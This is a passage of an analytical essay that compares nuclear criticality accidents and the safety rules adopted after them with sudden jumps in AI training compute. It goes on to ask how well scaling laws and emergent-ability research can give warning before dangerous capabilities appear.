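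Nothing else held the gap open when the screwdriver slipped, but accounts differ on whether there was a backup. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had placed wedges to stop the shell from dropping, but that they failed. Wellerstein writes that Slotin had removed a spacer just before the slip.

Neutron counters and chart recorders were running throughout. Schreiber concluded that they made no difference, because the neutrons had increased too quickly for any automatic safety device he had seen at Los Alamos. The physics supports his conclusion. In McLaughlin and colleagues' account of the burst, k passed prompt criticality by only about 0.0002, roughly a tenth of plutonium's delayed neutron share. If a prompt generation in solid plutonium takes about ten nanoseconds, the reaction would then grow nearly 500-million-fold in a thousandth of a second. In the Department of Energy's reactor example, growth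 on that scale takes one second.

Schreiber put the flash at no more than a few tenths of a second, and McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Slotin had the shell off within half a second. Even that quick a reaction was far too slow to stop the first surge. The plutonium probably stopped it by expanding as it heated, which let more neutrons escape and lowered k. Slotin ended the remaining reaction by removing the shell. Crossing the threshold abruptly was enough to kill him at arm's length, but it did not produce a bomb's explosion. The roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions released about enough energy to bring a mug of water to the boil, and the thin nickel coating on the core did not break.

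### Remote control and stepwise rules

Los Alamos stopped all criticality work after Slotin's accident. Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on, according to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016). During the war, the laboratory had put speed ahead of safety, and hand-built assemblies were quick to change. A memo soon after the accident recommended remote control and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law", meaning that people should stand further away. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so moving from one metre to a quarter of a mile away reduces the dose by a factor of about 160,000, before counting what the air absorbs.

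The new laboratory opened in April 1947, with its control room a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. The rules that came with it, as *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* lists them, included the following:

- Crews had to work remotely unless the assembly could go critical only through several unlikely and independent accidents at once.
- They had to monitor the neutrons and assemble slowly enough for a person to respond.
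- They had to predict the critical point from subcritical measurements.
- Each assembly needed two independent safety devices, either of which could stop the chain reaction.
- Crews had to follow written procedures.

The speed limit and the required prediction were meant to preserve the warning, while distance and the safety devices protected people if the warning failed. In Malenfant's more detailed account of the stepwise approach, the crew plots the result after each step and has someone else verify it before going on. The check gives the neutron count time to settle and can catch one person's misreading. He allows an exception for assemblies the crew already understands well.

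Schreiber doubted that new rules alone would help, since Slotin had nominally complied with the old ones. He wanted several people to review each plan, and any one of them could veto it. He also wanted observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous, and he thought anyone who was no longer nervous about the work should move to another job.

Remote control also worried Schreiber. It would have protected everyone from this burst, but it would also have removed the person who ended the reaction. Schreiber thought that without something equally quick in his place, the burst might have become "a real explosion". In his words, "Slotin was that safety device." The laboratory responded by building machines that could reverse each movement and by relying on gravity, which can pull a part away without power or a quick decision. Paxton describes gravity as the most reliable way to make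 an assembly fail safely.

Operating assemblies from a distance protected people well. Paxton counts six occasions on which a remotely controlled assembly at the site unintentionally reached prompt criticality, plus two accidents with an assembly called Lady Godiva. None caused a death or disabling injury. Lady Godiva also produced about a thousand prompt bursts in total, nearly all intentional, which nobody could have attempted with people in the room. Elsewhere, experiments with metal assemblies still killed people, including two in the Soviet Union in 1968 and one in Russia in 1997, according to McLaughlin and colleagues' review.

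Moving people away from the experiments did not give them better warning, as two accidents from 1951 show. In one, at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, a crew was bringing a vessel of plutonium solution close to criticality. They withdrew a safety rod in steps by remote control but did not wait long enough between steps for the neutron count to settle, and the solution went supercritical. The accident injured no one, but it contaminated the experimental area, and the site abandoned the building after a later fire.

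At Los Alamos, a crew brought two pieces of uranium close together under water and measured an amplification of 65.5, which corresponds to a k of about 0.985. They then triggered the shutdown, and as the mechanism lifted one piece out, the rush of water swung the two closer together and drove them past prompt criticality. The crew's measurements were sound, but they covered only the approach, not the pieces' path on the way out. Testing can set off the event that people are trying to avoid. AI developers have had similar incidents, which a later section covers.

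### Two different jumps in nuclear history

Nuclear weapons also brought an abrupt historical jump in explosive power, which is easily confused with the behaviour of a core in a laboratory. Katja Grace (2015) separates the two in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million. Grace notes that when Yudkowsky and others compare AI to a nuclear pile, they mean the abrupt change in a single pile at its critical size, not this historical jump.

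Grace argues that the jump in explosive power came from switching to a different source of energy, with no intermediate source, and not from the pile's behaviour. Older explosives also run on chain reactions, but chemical ones. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, while a molecule of TNT releases about ten. That ratio would be just as large if fission had no threshold.

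She considers the objection that the threshold may matter after all, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, which prevented anyone from making small, weak nuclear weapons first. She answers that there was hardly any time to make them, since physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had improved smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, so the threshold accounts for at most a tiny part of the jump.

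Her figures for later years support the same conclusion. The best weapon became about 1,100 times as effective between 1945 and 1960, long after Fermi's pile first went critical. That growth came from years of redesign and testing and from the hydrogen bomb, which added fusion as another new source of energy.

Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, and she warns against treating the history of explosives as evidence that AI will advance just as abruptly. But her argument doesn't rule out the kind of accident that killed Daghlian. He had no time to respond because his brick raised k so far and so fast, regardless of the long-run trend in explosives. Similarly, a developer could make a jump too large to monitor even if the resulting model were no more capable than the trend had predicted.

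## How large a sudden jump in training compute could be

Daghlian's last brick was too large a step for a core already close to critical. The size of the jump an AI developer could make in training compute depends on how many chips it can get and power. A government could make a large jump possible by pooling the chips that rival companies now use separately. A large jump could also follow the end of a ban of several years on large training runs, if chips had kept piling up in the meantime.

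### A national project that pools private chips

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, considers what would happen if the US government combined private companies' AI chips and spent as heavily as it once did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. It estimates that such a project could carry out a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known when they wrote. Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict such a project.

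They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from money. At its peak, the Apollo programme took about 0.8 percent of US GDP, which today would be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assume three years of that, with 80 percent going on hardware. A dollar of hardware performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, improving by 30 percent a year. The run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, and lower-precision arithmetic doubles the speed. Multiplied together, this gives

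0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second calculation starts from chips. US companies held about $99 billion of AI hardware in mid-2025, and the sales trend at Nvidia, the main chip designer, suggested they would add about $230 billion a year. At that rate, by the end of 2027 they would have the computing power of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day training run on these chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the speed assumptions from the first calculation, it would use about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure.

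The two budgets nearly match, so the government would not have to outspend the companies by much. Most of the jump would come from putting everyone's chips into one run.

### How much of the jump is ordinary growth

A 10,000-fold increase in training compute has a recent precedent, though it was spread over many models. The compute used to train the largest language models grew by about that much between 2020 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

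Berg and Ho say the project would be about two years ahead of schedule, which is consistent with compute growing 4 times a year. The end of 2027 was two and a half years away when they wrote, and growth at that rate would multiply compute by 4^2.5, or 32, over that period. The project would multiply it by 500, which is about 16 times as much and equals two more years of growth.

The project looks less exceptional against a faster trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says training compute has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, but Epoch AI now estimates 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. At 5 times a year, ordinary growth accounts for a factor of 56, which leaves a factor of about nine, equivalent to 16 months of growth. As a separate check, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest run two years later might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents,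 and the project's 27 million is eleven times that.

The amount of warning, though, depends on how much more compute the new model uses than the largest model anyone has tested, rather than on how far it exceeds the trend. If companies kept training and testing larger models until the project took over their chips, that gap might be about tenfold. If the government took the chips at the start and trained nothing until 2027, the gap would be the full 500-fold.

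Berg and Ho also estimate that pooling alone, with no faster construction and the same fraction of chips in the largest run as before, would multiply compute by four to five, roughly a year's growth. The other factor of three or four presumably comes from giving nearly all the chips to one run, which companies don't normally do. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

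### Chips in late 2026

Private spending has since exceeded the budget that Berg and Ho imagined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3 percent of US GDP.

The chips may already exist. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of those sold, or about 14 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, if the five companies kept their share, they would have passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year before Berg and Ho's date. Some of those chips will not yet have a building or a power connection.

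Pooling only the leading developers' chips would produce a smaller jump. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they were using 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone, a little below Berg and Ho's range for consolidation. To go much higher, a government would also have to take chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller developers.

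One company could make a sizeable jump without pooling. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run on public record at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The real jump would probably be smaller. Developers have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025, and if the largest run has grown 5 times a year since Grok 4, it would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half what Colossus 2 could do. SpaceXAI also rents out part of the site.

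Computing capacity has grown quickly since GPT-4 was trained. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), Lee calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took.

### Power, factories and trial runs

Electricity looks like a tighter limit than Berg and Ho thought. They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. They considered this manageable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct that capacity to the project.

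But Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At its ratio of power to computing capacity, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 17 gigawatts. They would need about 12 gigawatts at the ratio for Meta's planned Hyperion site, which should have more efficient chips by 2028. Berg and Ho's estimate is probably lower because they scaled power down in line with their 40 percent utilization, but a chip still draws much of its power while waiting for data.

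No single site is close to either figure. The largest by power in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has just over 1 gigawatt. The largest under construction will have about 2.3 gigawatts when finished in 2028. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build. A pooled project would therefore have to spread one training run across many sites, which avoids the need for one very large power supply but makes the run harder to coordinate.

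Chip factories set a slower limit. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three firms supply most of the specialised memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced circuit-printing machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5 times a year since. More money can't quickly speed up that growth. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait.

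Epoch AI also expects investors to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and to check the returns before paying for the next step. They would then pause between steps, much as reactor operators do, but they would be checking revenue, which might be high even for a dangerous model.

Training compute can't keep growing faster than chip production, as it has been. Developers have kept up this pace partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips and partly by training for longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years, after which they could grow little faster than the chip supply. By then a government would have few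 chips left to add by pooling, unless it merged those two companies.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other obstacles. A national project might begin because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the chips it needed. Heavy government buying could raise prices, and the project might never get enough political support to begin.

Berg and Ho also note that before a very large run, developers do scaling experiments and trial runs to make sure the full run will work. These slow the scale-up because they have to happen one after another, which Berg and Ho suggest is partly why GPT-4.5, OpenAI's early-2025 model, took longer to train than expected. Trial runs could also give warning, because each produces a smaller model that someone could test for dangerous abilities, even if the developer made it for another purpose. A government in a hurry would still have reason to do trial runs, because a failed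 full run would waste months of work by hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### A pause followed by a restart

A compute overhang is the gap between the compute developers use for training and the compute they could quickly use if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Suppose governments banned training runs above a certain size for three years while factories went on making chips. When the ban ended, a developer could go straight to a far larger run, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. Some people who worry about AI risk oppose a pause for this reason.

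*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, gives the main reply. Progress depends on chips, algorithms, supporting software and skilled people, and a pause would reduce demand for all of them. Chip designers would invest less and fewer people would join the field. Many of the remaining steps have to happen in order, so developers couldn't catch up at once. The essay adds that a pause directly provides more time, and that critics of a pause tend to give this less weight than the side effect of faster progress afterwards.

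One commenter answered with a calculation. Over three years, three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would let a dollar buy 64 times as much computing. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and willingness to spend would double every year, for a factor of eight. Multiplying the three factors gives about 32,000.

The hardware figure is far too high. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, which is a factor of 3.3 over three years. Using that factor lowers the total to about 1,700, most of which comes from the guess about algorithms. The commenter's jump would be 26-fold in raw operations.

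The table uses recent growth rates to roughly estimate the jump in training compute after a three-year pause, leaving out algorithms. The first row assumes that a developer's largest run catches up completely. The other rows assume that it uses the same fraction of the world's chips as before the pause.

| During the three-year pause | Size of the largest possible run at the restart, compared with before |
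|---|---|
| Developers prepare to return to the old trend of 5 times a year | 125 times |
| The world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year | 18 times |
| Spending on chips stops growing, but chips keep improving | 5 times |
| Nobody buys any chips | No change |

The dispute is therefore mostly about what chip buyers would do. The essay assumes that they respond to the prospects for new models. Its critics reply that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, and that companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models. That reply has become stronger since 2023. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. But some of today's spending is surely a bet on models that don't exist yet, and a ban would discourage that spending. A restart 5 to 18 times larger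 seems more plausible than either extreme, not counting any gains from better algorithms.

There is little evidence of such rebounds in other technologies. The nearest case is the land speed record, which hardly advanced between 1939 and 1963. War had diverted industry, while engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose sharply within two years, though not all the way back to the earlier trend. Optical fibre also stalled and then caught up quickly, but the cause was technical, since the next design needed three improvements at once. These cases suggest that a full rebound is unlikely, but they are weak evidence because governments have rarely banned progress in an important technology and then lifted the ban completely.

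A government that ends a pause can also avoid the jump by raising the limit in stages and requiring a checkpoint test at each stage. It would have less control if the ban collapsed, for instance because a rival country had broken it. Short pauses lead to only a small jump. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which a later section covers, lasted two weeks or less, and training compute that grows fivefold a year grows about 6 percent in two weeks.

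### Whether there would be time to test

Restarting training after a pause would be quicker than building new sites, because the chips would already be in place. Preparation would take some time, but the run itself might take only about 100 days. Building the sites takes years, and outsiders can watch it on satellite images, so they would know something large was coming, though not what the model would be able to do.

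Even then, a run would pass through much of the familiar range of training compute very quickly. The table shows Berg and Ho's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming a steady speed for 100 days.

| Time since the start | FLOP so far | Equivalent training run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 6 hours | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |
| 2.5 days | 5 × 10²⁷ | Largest in late 2026, at 5 times a year from Grok 4 |
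| 13 days | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | Largest at the end of 2027, on the same trend |
| 100 days | 2 × 10²⁹ | The complete run |

Suppose a thorough set of tests takes a month. On the present trend, the compute used in the largest training run grows by about 14 percent in that time, so testers can more or less keep up. If the developers of the giant run saved a copy of the model after six hours and kept training while others tested it, by the time the results came back they would have used 120 times as much compute as had gone into the saved copy. The same delay matters much less late in the run, because total compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 between day 70 and day 100.

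The developers could pause a training run for a month and lose only time and money, whereas Slotin had about a thousandth of a second before the first surge. Berg and Ho's first calculation implies about $590 billion of hardware, and writing that off over four years costs about $400 million a day. The developers could give the chips other work during a pause, but they would feel pressure to keep the pauses few and short.

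A model saved partway through training is also an imperfect sample. Developers choose a model's size to suit the whole run, and they usually make the corrections smaller towards the end, which improves performance noticeably. An unfinished model can therefore be weaker than one designed for the same compute, and tests on it may make a dangerous ability look further away than it is. The reactor operators' first forecast was wrong in the same direction, at 22 inches when the answer was 13. Separate, finished models trained with perhaps a tenth and a third of the full compute would be better samples, and together they would add less than half to the compute the run needs.

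## What small training runs reveal about larger ones

Trial runs and smaller finished models can warn of danger only if developers can use them to predict what the full-size model will do. Developers can estimate a model's average prediction error by extending a trend line a long way, much as reactor operators extend a plot of the inverse count. But the line does not show when a dangerous ability will appear, and many abilities do not follow it.

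### How prediction error falls with compute

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. It gives every possible fragment a probability, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.00 means a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right fragment, and a loss of 2.00 means about 14 percent.

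Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual formula, called a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss can't fall below with any amount of compute, and A and α are constants that developers estimate from their own runs. If they subtract the floor and plot the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line with a gentle slope. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), doubling a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) multiplied its loss by 0.95. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the loss by only 40 percent.

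Suppose a developer trains models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further drop is 0.8 times the one before, the next two will be about 0.26 and 0.20, so the developer can predict a loss of 2.02 at 1,000 units and 1.82 at 10,000. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the drops from the first measurement onwards would add up to 2.00, so the loss would approach 1.00 but never fall below it.

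Small errors in the measured losses cause larger errors in the forecast the further it extends. If the third loss had come out at 2.30 instead of 2.28, the same method would predict 1.91 at 10,000 units instead of 1.82, and 1.56 at 100 million units instead of 1.34. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of models up to eight times as large. For still larger models, forecasts from separate batches of runs diverged, mainly because each batch implied a different floor for the loss.

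They also found that the losses of small models are useful only if the models are carefully tuned. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction during training. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. A badly tuned run is a bit like a neutron count that has not settled, since the number is correct but lies off the curve.

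The reactor crew could use the inverse count to judge how close they were to criticality, because the count reaches zero at that point. Loss approaches a floor that no model ever reaches, and even a perfect forecast of it doesn't show when a model will gain a particular ability. A developer could predict a loss of 1.82 exactly and have no idea whether a model with that loss can break into a computer network.

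### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss, which OpenAI measured on internal code kept out of the training data.

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems that a computer can mark automatically. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of this rate, averaged across problems, fell roughly as a power of compute. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's results on six groups of problems sorted by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very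 accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The problems that OpenAI left out matter more for giving warning. It excluded the 15 hardest because the method works only where every small model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one is too hard to measure. OpenAI could extrapolate from a signal it could already measure, but on the hardest problems it had no such signal, like a reactor crew without a neutron source.

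OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was good given the odds at the time. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

By then researchers were arguing about whether abilities could appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and collects dozens of examples. In three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as on compute.

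Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and a later model, Chinchilla, did no better than guessing, even with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the basic design and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM, which had a similar design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it did better than chance. Even people who knew the models well had drawn the wrong conclusion from the earlier results about what five times as much training compute would do.

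In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If an answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

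Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has to get every step right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. At 95 percent per step, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In the table, each model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one above it. The last column gives a forecast based on the two rows above, assuming that the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor again.

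| Mistakes per step | Success on all 20 steps | Minus log of success | Success predicted from the two rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.46 | – |
| 10% | 12% | 2.11 | – |
| 5% | 36% | 1.03 | 37% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.51 | 61% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 0.25 | 78% |

The success rate seems to jump suddenly from zero, but its logarithm changes so regularly that results from two weak models are enough to predict the third's. OpenAI extrapolated this logarithm for HumanEval. As with the inverse count in a reactor, prediction depends mostly on choosing the right quantity to plot. A tester who gave the first model 50 attempts and recorded only whole-task results would have a better than even chance of seeing no successes. Marking the steps separately would show that the model got four out of five right.

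Better scoring gives testers a warning, but the ability still appears just as suddenly to everyone else. Someone who needs all 20 steps done, such as a criminal planning an intrusion, would find the first model nearly useless and the third one useful. If a developer went directly from the first to the third, nobody would see the middle model, which succeeds 12 percent of the time.

### Jumps that remain under better scoring

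Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tasks, they found that models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But they noted that abilities also emerged on tasks where a model only has to choose between options, which the lack of partial credit cannot explain.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model raises its probability for the right option from 10 to 30 percent. It still scores zero if one wrong option has 35 percent, but it gets full marks if the wrong options share the remainder evenly.

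Some jumps in performance still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on two large exam-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, for models saved at many points during training. Accuracy stayed flat until loss fell below a certain value, then rose. Two continuous measures, including the probability of the right answer, began to improve at the same loss value.

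Chance also affects the result, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so two runs with identical settings give different models. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks of several sizes, 200 times each, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. The split first appeared abruptly at a minimum size, but the share of successful runs then rose gradually as size increased.

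A developer who trains one model at each size will usually miss this early stage. If 5 percent of runs at some size succeed, a single run has a 95 percent chance of missing the ability, and a developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs is affordable for a toy network but not for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhao and colleagues avoided this cost by resetting the last layer of a finished language model in 80 different ways and retraining each version on a mixture that included exam questions. Only some of the 80 versions learned to answer in the right format when the model had half a billion parameters, but all of them did when it had 1.5 billion.

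The timing within a run is random too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. In the models that learned it, the probability assigned to the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, less than 1 percent of the training run apart. Larger models tended to make the jump earlier.

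The team also found that the jump occurred because parts of the network learned which earlier digits to attend to. When the researchers copied those patterns of attention into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared at once. This explains the jump but cannot predict it, because the patterns come from a later version of the model.

### How often scores follow a trend

All these cases could be exceptions, so it matters how common they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores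 in one set of experiments changed direction as models improved, while in another they followed a clean line, even though both sets included models trained on the same collection of web text.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The Apple team trained 130 models and fitted a formula much like OpenAI's to scores on twelve popular tests. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

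The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Once a model has begun to show an ability, its developers can often predict how good the next model will be at it. That is useful for planning, but a warning has to come before the ability appears.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

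Researchers have tried several ways to find a signal while ordinary scores are still at zero or at chance. The most direct is to let the model try many more times. In the 20-step example, a model that makes mistakes on 30 percent of steps completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so 10,000 attempts would yield about eight successes, enough for a rough estimate. A model that makes mistakes on half the steps would succeed only about once in a million attempts, so 10,000 attempts would probably yield none.

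In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues gave maths problems to the Pythia family of models, whose training compute spans about five orders of magnitude, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They then tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's training compute, or about a thirtieth for predicting success within 10,000 attempts.

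They also tried measuring the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, which testers can do even if the model never produces one. The relationship between this probability and the pass rate barely changed over all five orders of magnitude. Using it did not make the final forecasts more accurate, but a signal this steady could be useful for abilities that small models never display. It does require someone to have already written the solution, which limits its use for cyberattacks that nobody has invented yet.

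Repeated attempts can also show what a model will do at much greater volumes of use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how likely a model was to give out information about dangerous substances in response to each query, even if it usually refused. They then extrapolated from the worst few queries in a small sample to the worst one in a large sample. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all their tests of the worst query, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method covers one model under heavier use, so it bears more on launching many copies than on training a larger model.

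The standard way to extrapolate success rates to more attempts is to fit a straight line on logarithmic scales. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this line often diverges badly from the true rates and can predict rates above 100 percent. A method that concentrates its attempts on the most informative problems predicted them more accurately.

Another approach is to give a weak model extra training on the task, called fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 3 billion parameters that scored at or near chance on four tests, varying the number of examples. The more examples they used, the weaker the model at which the ability first appeared. By extrapolating back to almost no examples, they could estimate how good a model would have to be to show the ability without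 fine-tuning. The estimates were accurate on all four tests, but only for abilities that were close to appearing. On two tests the method worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared, and on the other two with about half.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the best of the four results, a factor of 4.3, gives about eleven months of warning, and the worst, a factor of 1.9, gives about five. A developer who increased compute tenfold in one step would exceed both factors. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are far short of OpenAI's 1,000, but OpenAI was predicting success on problems that its small models could already solve sometimes. They also made a forecast for APPS, a harder coding test on which every model in Meta's Llama 2 family scored close to zero. They estimated that the ability would appear at about 325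 billion parameters, nearly five times the size of the largest Llama 2 model, but they had no larger Llama 2 model on which to test the estimate.

The closest counterpart to a neutron source is a measurement made inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. The time this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 15 percent of the training run in advance.

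Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking at the previous word is useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. The result covers small models and an ability whose workings researchers already understood. Nobody has a comparable account of how models plan a cyberattack, which probably draws on many components.

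### GPT-4.5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

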